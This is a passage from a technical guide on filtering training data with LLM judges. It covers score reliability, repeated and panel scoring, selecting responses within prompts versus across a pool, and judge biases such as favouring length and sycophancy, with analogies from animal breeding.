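*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the largest of these studies with repeated scores on a numerical scale. Twelve judges, including several Claude models from versions 4 to 4.6, each scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times. The reported variances imply a correlation of about 0.91 between two scorings by the same judge and about 0.72 between scorings by two different judges. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, or 0.22 to 0.31 when squared. A developer who had only repeated the scoring would have greatly overestimated the quality share.

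The judges also differed in how harshly they marked. Their average scores for the same essays spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A uniformly harsh judge ranks examples as a lenient one does, so harshness doesn't affect which examples are selected when one judge scores the whole pool and developers keep the top share. It does matter when developers filter by a fixed threshold, as the *Bagpiper* developers found when they changed judges, or when the judge changes partway through the pool. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points on average. For four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied, scoring the same 20 essays before and after was usually enough to detect the change.

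Some versions of the intraclass correlation count differences in harshness between raters as error. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses one of these because it measures agreement on the scores themselves. A version that ignores harshness is more suitable when the filter keeps the top-scoring share of the data.

### Compare the scores with careful labels

When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the developers can use the results as labels. Otherwise, they need people to check the answers more carefully than the judge does. With 200 accurate labels, a quality share of 0.40 would have a standard error of about 0.05.

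The result depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* by Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), 36 of 54 judges correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average of three experts' scores, which would mean a quality share of at least 0.64. The judges were given a correct answer to compare with, which makes the task much easier than grading an essay.

A judge can be reliable without measuring quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with small changes to their instructions: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the quality of a response takes the place of ability, and each version of the instructions takes the place of a question. The model estimates the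 underlying quality of each response and the quality levels at which each version moves from one score to the next. Choi and colleagues measured reliability as the fraction of the variance in estimated quality that was not estimation error. For judges of generated images, this fraction was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet the scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

Human labels contain errors too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.49 to 0.55. Errors in the labels make the judge look worse than it is. If the errors of raters and judge are unrelated, developers can correct for this:

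quality share = (correlation of scores with labels)²/reliability of labels.

In the invented pool, labels with a reliability of 0.75 would correlate with the score at 0.55 instead of 0.63. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, and dividing that by 0.75 recovers the quality share of 0.40. For Sunkavalli's essays, a label reliability of 0.7 would raise the estimated quality share to between 0.32 and 0.45, but the labels' actual reliability is unknown because the collection has only one human score for each essay.

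If human raters make the same mistakes as the judge, the corrected quality share will be too high. Raters who don't check facts may share the judge's preference for long, confident answers, and that preference will be counted as quality. More raters of the same kind won't fix this, so a few hundred thoroughly checked examples are better than thousands checked quickly.

### Reliability belongs to the judge and the pool together

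The intraclass correlation depends on the pool of examples as well as the judge, because B, the variance between examples, is larger when the examples differ more. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If that noise stayed the same but the answers' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same judge's reliability would be 2.25/(2.25 + 0.36), or 0.86.

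Zhu showed this effect with a related coefficient. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared statements, so it was known which of the ten statements on a checklist each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each statement was present, and got 4.72% of the verdicts that Zhu could analyse wrong. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

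In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in the number of statements they contained. The coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers differed only by chance to 0.68 when they differed most. A judge with a 10% error rate had a coefficient of 0.451 on one set of answers, about the same as the 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set. This coefficient measures consistency across checklist items, not repeated scorings, but the intraclass correlation depends on the spread of the answers in the same way.

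Developers therefore can't apply a reliability figure from a benchmark to a training pool, especially one they have already filtered. If the invented judge scored the 20,000 kept examples again, its reliability would be about 0.44 instead of 0.60, because the filtering removed nearly half of the variance that recurs when the judge rescores examples but left the noise as large as before. Reliability also falls when all the answers come from one model. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that judges were about three times as inconsistent when comparing such answers as when comparing answers from six models of different strengths.

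For this reason Zhu objects to the threshold used by Choi and colleagues, who accept a reliability above 0.7 and take a low one to mean that the model itself is unfit to judge. Their results give the objection some support. All seven judges had reliabilities below 0.54 when rating whether replies in a conversation were understandable, and above 0.80 when rating the fluency of summaries. The material and the rating scale seem to have mattered more than the choice of judge. A report on a judge should therefore give the spread of the scores alongside the reliability.

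### What repeated scoring gains

Once developers know the reliability, they can calculate whether it pays to score every example several times. Let the score have a variance of 1 and a reliability of r. The part that recurs has variance r, and it is the same in every scoring. The noise has variance 1 − r, and averaging n independent scorings reduces this to (1 − r)/n. The reliability of the average is therefore

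r/(r + (1 − r)/n) = n·r/(1 + (n − 1)·r).

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula, and breeders use the same calculation for animals with several records. With r = 0.60 and four scorings, it gives 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. The quality share rises in the same proportion, from 0.40 to 0.57. If the developers keep the top 20%, the results are as follows:

| Scorings per example | Reliability | Quality share | Gain in standard deviations of quality |
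|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

The second scoring adds 0.10 to the gain, and all further scorings together add 0.15. Averaging doesn't remove the judge's stable bias, so the gain never reaches the 1.40 of a perfect judge. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Averaging breaks some of the ties on a short scale, because the mean of four marks from 1 to 5 can take 17 values, but it can't separate examples that get a 5 every time.

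Scoring the invented pool four times takes 400,000 calls. The developers could instead score everything once, then score only the higher-scoring half three more times, which takes 250,000 calls. They would lose only about 3% of the examples that scoring the whole pool four times would have selected. Yagubyan recommends a similar approach for benchmarks, scoring every item a few times and the doubtful ones many more times.

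The formula also works for human raters. If a single rating has a reliability between 0.49 and 0.55, the average of three ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.74 to 0.78.

### Averaging judges that share errors

Averaging scores from different judges can remove some of the bias that repeated scoring by one judge leaves. In the invented pool, the judges share only half of the stable bias. Four judges that score each example once, each with its own wording, would raise the quality share to 0.64 and the gain to 1.12. Four scorings by one judge would give a gain of 1.06. Kishore reached a similar result with simulated ratings. Five repeated calls to one model raised the reliability across wordings and models from 0.74 to 0.78, whereas four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

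This gain also levels off, because some errors are common to all the judges. If each judge's errors have variance v and any two judges' errors correlate at c, the error in the average of n judges has variance v·(1 + (n − 1)·c)/n. That is the same as for

n/(1 + (n − 1)·c)

judges with independent errors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/c. In the invented pool c is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, so even a very large panel is worth only six independent judges. Its gain would be 1.25.

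Real judges often share more of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges provided 90% of that number, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

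More capable judges don't necessarily have more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' verdicts on which of two responses is better. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, made ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Using judges from several companies didn't help much, since judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same one. These correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts, so developers shouldn't use them directly in a calculation for numerical scores.

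A panel's judges also need to be accurate, not just independent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs. The three leading models from different companies did slightly better, at 93.3%, although they were equivalent to far fewer independent judges. The small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge equalled or beat the whole panel. Developers can use half of the careful labels to choose the judge or panel from their own pool that correlates best with those labels, then measure its quality share on the other half.

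## Decide whether examples compete within a prompt or across the pool

Many pools contain several responses to each prompt, and developers can use the same scores to filter them in two ways. They can keep the best response to each prompt, which is called rejection sampling or best-of-n selection. *TCIA* (2025), a recipe for instruction data, has a judge rate each response on five criteria and keeps only the one with the highest average. Developers can instead rank the whole pool and keep the top share.

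If a pool has five responses to each prompt, keeping the best response to each prompt and keeping the top 20% of the pool both leave 20% of the data, but they keep different examples. If the judge gave an extra point to every response to one prompt, the best response to that prompt wouldn't change, but more of the responses to it would reach the top 20% of the pool.

### Selection within and between families

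Pig breeders face the same choice. Piglets in a litter share their parents and their mother's milk. A breeder who keeps the heaviest pigs in the herd will take many from litters whose mothers had plenty of milk, even if the pigs' genes are ordinary. Keeping the heaviest pig in each litter, which breeders call within-family selection, avoids this error because littermates had the same mother. It also slows inbreeding, since every family stays in the herd.

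The drawback is that some litters do have better genes. In families of full siblings, about half of the variance in breeding value lies between families, and within-family selection can't use that half. Between-family selection, which keeps or rejects whole litters by their average weight, uses only that half. Selecting the heaviest pigs regardless of litter uses both halves.

In a training pool, the prompt corresponds to the family and its responses to the siblings. All the responses to a prompt may score well because they are good, because the question is easy or because the judge favours the topic. Half of the variance lies between families, but no similar rule holds for prompts, so developers have to measure how much of the variance lies between prompts.

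### Splitting the score into two parts

The prompt part of a score is the average that responses to that prompt would receive. The response part is one response's score minus that average. Quality has the same two parts.

Suppose the invented pool of 100,000 examples has five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and half the variance in both quality and stable bias lies between prompts. The noise is independent for each response, so all of its variance lies within prompts.

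| Variance of | Prompt part | Response part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stable bias | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Keeping the top 20% of the pool has an intensity of 1.40. It raises the prompt part of quality by 1.40 × 0.20 = 0.28 and the response part by another 0.28, which add up to the familiar gain of 0.56. The best of five responses has an intensity of only 1.163, and this acts on the response part alone:

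gain = 1.163 × 0.20/√0.70 = 0.28.

Both designs therefore gain the same amount from selecting better responses to a given prompt. The pool-wide cut gains a further 0.28 from selecting prompts whose responses are better on average.

Whether that second gain is useful depends on why those prompts have better responses. If the low-scoring prompts are garbled or impossible to answer, the model is better off without them. But if they are hard, the filter removes the questions on which the model most needs good examples. In the invented pool, the cut would keep 46% of the responses to the highest-scoring fifth of prompts and only 3% of those to the lowest-scoring fifth. About 44% of the prompts would lose all five responses, compared with 33% by chance if the prompts did not differ in score.

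### How well judges choose between responses to one prompt

A judge can tell good prompts from bad ones and still be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. In March 2026, Landesberg measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels that came with the data, treating the labels as the true quality.

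The scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 across all responses but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% in the labels. Agreement about differences between prompts therefore produced nearly nine tenths of the overall correlation.

Landesberg then had the judge choose the best of the four responses. Its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieved, was 21.0%. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing. Ties, which affected 67% of pairs, contributed to the low recovery.

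By the gain formula, a judge should achieve a fraction of the possible gain equal to its correlation with quality, and for best-of-n selection that means the correlation within prompts. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts fits this well:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
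| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These models are all at least a generation old, and current judges may do better. The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, but it overstates the share of the possible gain that each achieves. The correlation within prompts is much closer to the actual share, although it puts GPT-4.1-mini slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which had the higher recovery.

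Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to the four ordinary ones for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at choosing between the original four.

The judge was much better at choosing between two responses when it compared them directly than when it scored each separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Recovery was inflated by 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. Still, when the separate scores tied but the labels differed, direct comparison was right about 78% of the time.

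The improvement did not carry over to choices among four responses. When the judge compared all six possible pairs, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3%, against 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, but on only 40 prompts. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts had found higher recovery with comparisons (51.3%) than with scores (20.7%), but nearly all of those prompts were missing some of the six comparisons. Developers who want to use comparisons in a best-of-four filter should therefore test them on their own pool.

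Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. In a trial on 500 prompts, the top score was tied on 99% of prompts with a single score per response and on 29% with an average of five. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when they were close gave most of that improvement with about a quarter of the extra calls.

Landesberg trained no models, so these results show how well judges select responses but not what a model would learn from the selection.

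### Comparing scores across prompts

A pool-wide cut benefits from agreement about prompts if the prompt part of the score reflects quality. There is reason to doubt that a reward model's score does this, because Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. It doesn't make the reward for a poem comparable with the reward for a proof.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether such scores can still select responses across prompts. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public collection in which people rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They scored the responses with six reward models and kept the top 30% by each model's scores. The kept responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings themselves.

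They then estimated the prompt part of each score as the average score of twelve other responses generated for the same prompt, and subtracted it. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell by 0.10 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and by 0.22 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompt part therefore carried information about quality.

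The part of the score that varies between prompts also carried bias. On HelpSteer, 45–65% of the variance in the reward models' scores lay between prompts, against 26% for the human ratings. Some of this gap comes from noise in the ratings, since only one person rated each response. The contrast is clearer on HelpSteer2, a later collection. Its human ratings barely varied between prompts, but 34–64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores still lay between prompts. Judged by those ratings, nearly all of the models' between-prompt variance was bias. Prompt length may be one cause, since most of the reward models gave lower scores to responses to long prompts, although people did not rate those responses measurably lower.

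Benchmarks such as RewardBench compare responses only within prompts, so the leading model may not be the best for a pool-wide cut. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a requirement to match the average rating of each prompt. At the larger size, the model without the requirement ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each model selected from the whole pool, the average rating of its choices was 0.12 points lower than that of the other model's.

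In a preliminary training test, one pool was filtered twice, once with the original scores and once with the adjusted ones, and a small model was fine-tuned on preference pairs from each selection. Only 30% of the combined examples appeared in both selections, but the evaluating judges preferred neither model. Those judges often reversed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

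### What AlpaGasus kept and removed

The *AlpaGasus* filter of 2023 changed the mix of prompts as well as the responses. Chen and colleagues began with the Alpaca collection of 52,002 examples, whose responses came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated each response for accuracy, and they kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. Alpaca has one response per prompt, so rejecting a response also removed its prompt.

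Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the kept examples, on all 52,002, and on a random 9,000. With GPT-4 as judge, the models trained on the kept examples did better than both alternatives on four sets of test instructions. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and full data. Across 160 prompts, the filtered version won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. A looser cutoff of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and gave no consistent advantage over the full data. These comparisons do not show whether a simpler rule, such as keeping the longest responses, would have worked as well.

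The filter removed 88.2% of coding examples, compared with 82.3% of all examples. Chen and colleagues counted an example as coding if it contained the name of one of four programming languages, and the filter reduced these from 718 to 85. They also compared the smaller models on 29 skills. The model trained on filtered data did at least as well as the one trained on all the data in 22 skills, but showed no advantage in the other seven, which included code generation. They attributed this to the loss of coding examples and recommended keeping the training data balanced across categories.

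That explanation is plausible, but their own figures give it little support. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 127 coding examples, so most of the fall from 718 came from having a smaller training set. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, coding did not get worse at all:

| Benchmark, 7-billion-parameter model | Random 9,000 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
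|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The differences on HumanEval are about one problem out of 164. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the model trained on filtered data scored lower than the one trained on everything but higher than the one trained on a random selection. The loss seems to come from using less data, and filtering recovered part of it.

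### Topics and difficulty

A small difference in average scores can change the mix of topics considerably. Suppose code makes up 10% of a pool and scores half a standard deviation lower than everything else. If the filter kept the top 20% of the pool, code would make up only about 5% of the training set. This would happen whether the code was worse or the judge underrated it.

*ZGCM-1* (He, Liang and colleagues, September 2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, reports an experiment with three versions of the same fine-tuning pool. The first was filtered only by basic checks of format and structure. The second excluded examples that a model-based filter had marked for review or deletion. The third and strictest kept only examples that passed every check on quality, style and capability.

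| Benchmark | Basic checks, 2.08 million examples | Broad filter, 1.83 million | Strict filter, 1.15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
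| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The strict filter's mean is higher only because of BBH. Without that benchmark, it would be 68.87, compared with 69.64 for the basic checks, which weakens the developers' conclusion that quality matters more than volume. The two coding benchmarks moved in opposite directions, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering harms coding in general. It also had no randomly selected subset of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having 45% less data.

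A filter for correct answers also tends to remove difficult questions, because models get more of them wrong. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of coding models, reports this effect after discarding responses that a judge scored low for correctness. To recover the hard examples, *Seed-Coder* ran the code in a sandbox and had the model correct its mistakes, which improves those examples instead of lowering the standard for them.

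Similar gaps can appear in pretraining data. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a widely used quality classifier for web text seemed to favour passages that help with reading comprehension over passages related to code. The best results came from combining the filtered text with code selected for its diversity.

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, made a more direct comparison of selecting for quality and selecting for variety. They generated 300,000 mathematics problems and had a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters attempt each one 16 times. They dropped problems that it solved almost always or almost never, and paired each of the remaining 150,000 or so with one correct solution. From these they drew training sets of between about 4,000 and 33,000 examples in four ways:

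- at random
- for quality, by which they meant difficulty: the lower the model's success rate on a problem, the higher its quality
- for diversity, by covering as many combinations of mathematical skills as possible
- for both, by choosing diverse combinations of skills and then difficult problems within each

They fine-tuned the same Gemma model on each set and tested it on MATH, which resembles the problems they had started from, and on AIME, a harder competition with less similar problems. Selecting for quality improved results on MATH and selecting for diversity did not, but the diverse set did better on AIME. With 96 attempts per problem, the model trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the AIME problems at least once, against 19% for the model trained on a random set. The advantage was unclear with fewer than 16 attempts, and the six-point difference may amount to very few problems,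 since an AIME paper has only 15. Selecting for both quality and diversity gave the best results on both tests at nearly every size.

Quality meant difficulty in this experiment, so the results provide little evidence about a judge's scores. If anything, they suggest that a pool-wide cut can favour the wrong prompts. A judge that rewards correct answers favours easy problems, but Havrilla and colleagues found that the model learned more from harder ones, even though the hardest were the most likely to contain mistakes. With the largest training sets, moving from mostly easy to mostly hard problems raised the MATH score by more than 2.5 points.

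### Choosing a design

Keeping the best response to each prompt makes sense when developers have already chosen their prompts with care. It keeps their mix of topics and their hard questions, and any bias that affects all the responses to a prompt equally doesn't change which one is kept. However, developers need several responses per prompt and a judge that can tell them apart. They will also keep the best of five bad responses unless they set a minimum score and drop prompts whose best response falls below it.

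A pool-wide cut is the only option when each prompt has one response, as in most collections of human writing. It is also better at removing prompts that nobody could answer well. It needs scores comparable across prompts, and it is risky when low scores mainly indicate difficulty or an unpopular topic.

Careful labels can help developers decide, but labeling a random sample of single responses gives only the overall correlation. To measure the correlation within prompts, they have to label several responses to the same prompt, for example four responses to each of 50 prompts. They can also check whether the prompts with the lowest average scores are bad or just hard.

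Breeders sometimes combine the two kinds of selection in an index that weights the family average and the individual's difference from it separately. In the invented pool, the best weights would raise the pool-wide cut's gain only from 0.56 to 0.59. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a similar weighting on HelpSteer, and it changed the average rating of the kept responses by between −0.01 and +0.02 points.

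Quotas by topic are probably the more useful compromise. Developers divide the pool into topics and keep the top share of each. In the example with 10% code, keeping the top 20% of every topic would leave code at 10% of the training set and reduce the average score gain by only about 1%. The reduction is larger when topics differ more, and developers may have to keep poor examples from a topic that has few good ones.

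A cap is a looser version of the same idea. For one part of its training data, *ZGCM-1* ranked 277,298 records of coding agents at work with a scoring rule and kept the top 30,000, with at most 800 from any one software project. At least half of the selected records had the lowest qualifying score, 97. When so many examples tie at the cutoff, developers can often balance topics by choosing among them, without accepting lower scores.

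## Find out what the score rewards besides quality

A filter can change the length, formatting and tone of a training set as easily as its mix of topics. Breeders call this a correlated response, which means that a trait nobody selected for changes because it is correlated with one they did select for. Developers can predict the size of the change with the same formula that gives the gain in quality, and they can measure it right after filtering, without training a model.

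### How far a trait moves with the score

Let T be any trait of an example, such as its length. If T rises with the score J along a straight line, the derivation of the gain in quality works just as well with T in place of quality, and gives

change in T = i · Cov(T, J)/σ(J).

For the invented judge's stable bias, this is the 0.28 rise already found for the top 20%, or 0.63 of the bias's standard deviation.

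Dividing the change in a trait by the change in quality gives

change in T/change in quality = Cov(T, J)/Cov(Q, J).

The selection intensity has dropped out, and so has σ(J), the only place where noise enters the formula. The ratio of unwanted to wanted change is therefore the same for a mild cut and a strict one, and for a noisy judge and a consistent one. The invented pool shows this, with each rise given in the trait's own standard deviations:

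| Filter | Rise in quality | Rise in stable bias |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring, top 20% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| One scoring, top 5% | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Four scorings, top 20% | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| No noise, top 20% | 1.14 | 0.81 |

Filtering with a more repeatable judge selects more strongly for both quality and whatever the judge is biased toward. If the judge gives extra marks for length, developers who average four scores per example will get better and longer examples than if they had used one score. To change how strongly the filter favors length relative to quality, they have to change what the score measures or which examples are in the pool.

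The ratio stays constant only while both lines are straight. It changed in the flawed pool described earlier, where stricter cuts meant that a growing share of the examples that remained had an undeserved bonus.

Filtering can also make a trait more or less common because the trait is correlated with quality. If answers with worked examples are better on average, even a perfect judge will keep more of them. The covariance of such a trait with the score has one part due to quality and another due to the judge's bias, and simply comparing the kept answers with the pool shows only their sum.

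### Side effects in farm animals

Breeders use nearly the same formula. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give it as

correlated response = i · h₁ · h₂ · r · σ₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the selected trait and the other trait, r is the genetic correlation between them, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the other trait. The extra heritability is there because the formula predicts the next generation, while the formula for a filter stops at the training set.

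Their review covers more than 100 references on poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. These are some of the clearer differences:

| Animals and selected trait | Side effect | Selected animals | Comparison animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens, growth | Deaths by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Broiler chickens, growth | Defective growth of a leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys, body weight | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
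| Boars, lean growth | Weak forelegs | 29.5% | 18.4% |

The first two rows compare a commercial strain from 1991 with a line that goes back to 1957. They came from different original populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The turkey and pig comparisons used unselected control lines.

Results for dairy cows were mixed. In one experiment with only 20 cows, those from a line selected for milk took 217 days after calving to become pregnant again, compared with 74 days for unselected cows. In an experiment with 1,056 Jersey records, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and one with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend. A side effect that looks large in a small sample may be modest in a larger one.

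Rauw and colleagues found the most striking problems in broilers, which breeders had selected very intensely and almost entirely for body weight. Selection in pigs and cattle had been milder and had taken more traits into account. According to Groen Kennisnet, dairy breeders later shifted away from selecting mainly for milk production, after fertility problems became apparent around 2000.

Part of the biological explanation does not apply to training data. An animal has limited resources, and what it uses for growth is not available for fighting disease. No similar limit forces a good answer to be long or flattering. In a pool, such correlations come from the judge's preferences and the habits of whoever wrote the responses, so developers have more freedom to break them than breeders do.

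### The dispute over the tame foxes

The best-known example of a correlated response, Dmitry Belyaev's fox experiment, may not be a real one. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5% of males and 20% of females were allowed to breed in each generation. If tameness is normally distributed, those shares give an average selection intensity of about 1.73, roughly the same as keeping the top 10% of a pool. According to the usual account, within ten generations the foxes sought human attention and also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches.

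Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. White patches and some of the other traits had already appeared there. But 12% of the selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of unselected foxes for each trait. The original reports did not say whether these differences were statistically significant, however, and both populations were small, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one of them.

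Lord and colleagues proposed three tests for whether a trait is a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait must appear or increase sharply when selection begins, be significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one, and be more common among the tamer animals within the selected population. They found no species for which the evidence passed all three tests.

Others disagreed. *The domestication of the larynx* points to a repeat of the experiment with wild-caught rats, which also changed in ways nobody had selected for. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the three tests too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that much of the evidence from other species rests on bad comparisons. One study,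 for instance, compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses as their wild relatives, but Przewalski's horses descend from early domestic horses.

The same tests are much easier to apply to a filter. Developers who find many bulleted lists in their training set should first check how common lists were in the pool, because the model that wrote the responses may use them often. If lists are more common among the kept examples than in the pool, developers can check whether responses with lists also scored higher throughout the pool. Chance is rarely a problem with large sets. Among 20,000 examples drawn at random from the invented pool, the share with lists would typically differ from the pool's by about a third of a percentage point at most. Chance matters more when a filter keeps a few hundred examples.

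### What judges prefer when people do not

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how judges respond to five traits common in machine-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers rewrote responses to isolate each trait, because responses that differ in length, for example, usually differ in other ways too.

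GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of one trait, and then rewrote that version to remove the trait. The judges compared the two rewritten versions, so any other effect of rewriting would tend to appear in both. Each trait had 100 questions. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted.

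Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Without people's preferences as a baseline, the 47.5% rate would look neutral, and it would not be clear that the models mostly failed to penalise jargon that people disliked.

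The preference for structure was the strongest, at 89.5%, but people preferred the structured versions about as often, so by this test it was hardly a bias. It is unclear how these pairs were made, because the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, probably by mistake. On average over the five traits, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and the figure was more than half for jargon and for vagueness.

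Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as prompted judges. These judges preferred the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it less often than people did. A team that replaces a reward model with a prompted judge could therefore start selecting for flattery, even if it changes nothing else. All three judges are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

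On average, people mildly disliked these traits (the correlation between having more of a trait and winning was −0.12), while the reward models moderately favoured them (+0.36). These figures come from pairs constructed to differ in a single trait, so developers can't use them in the formula for a natural pool, where the traits vary less cleanly and quality varies more.

Part of the reward models' preference probably came from their training data. In 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train them, when only one response was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turned slight imbalances like these into stronger preferences.

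They then tried to retrain the preferences away. They took training pairs in which neither response had the trait and had GPT-4o add it to the one people had rejected. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon, taught the reward models that the trait goes with worse responses. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

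| Trait | Change in preference for the trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
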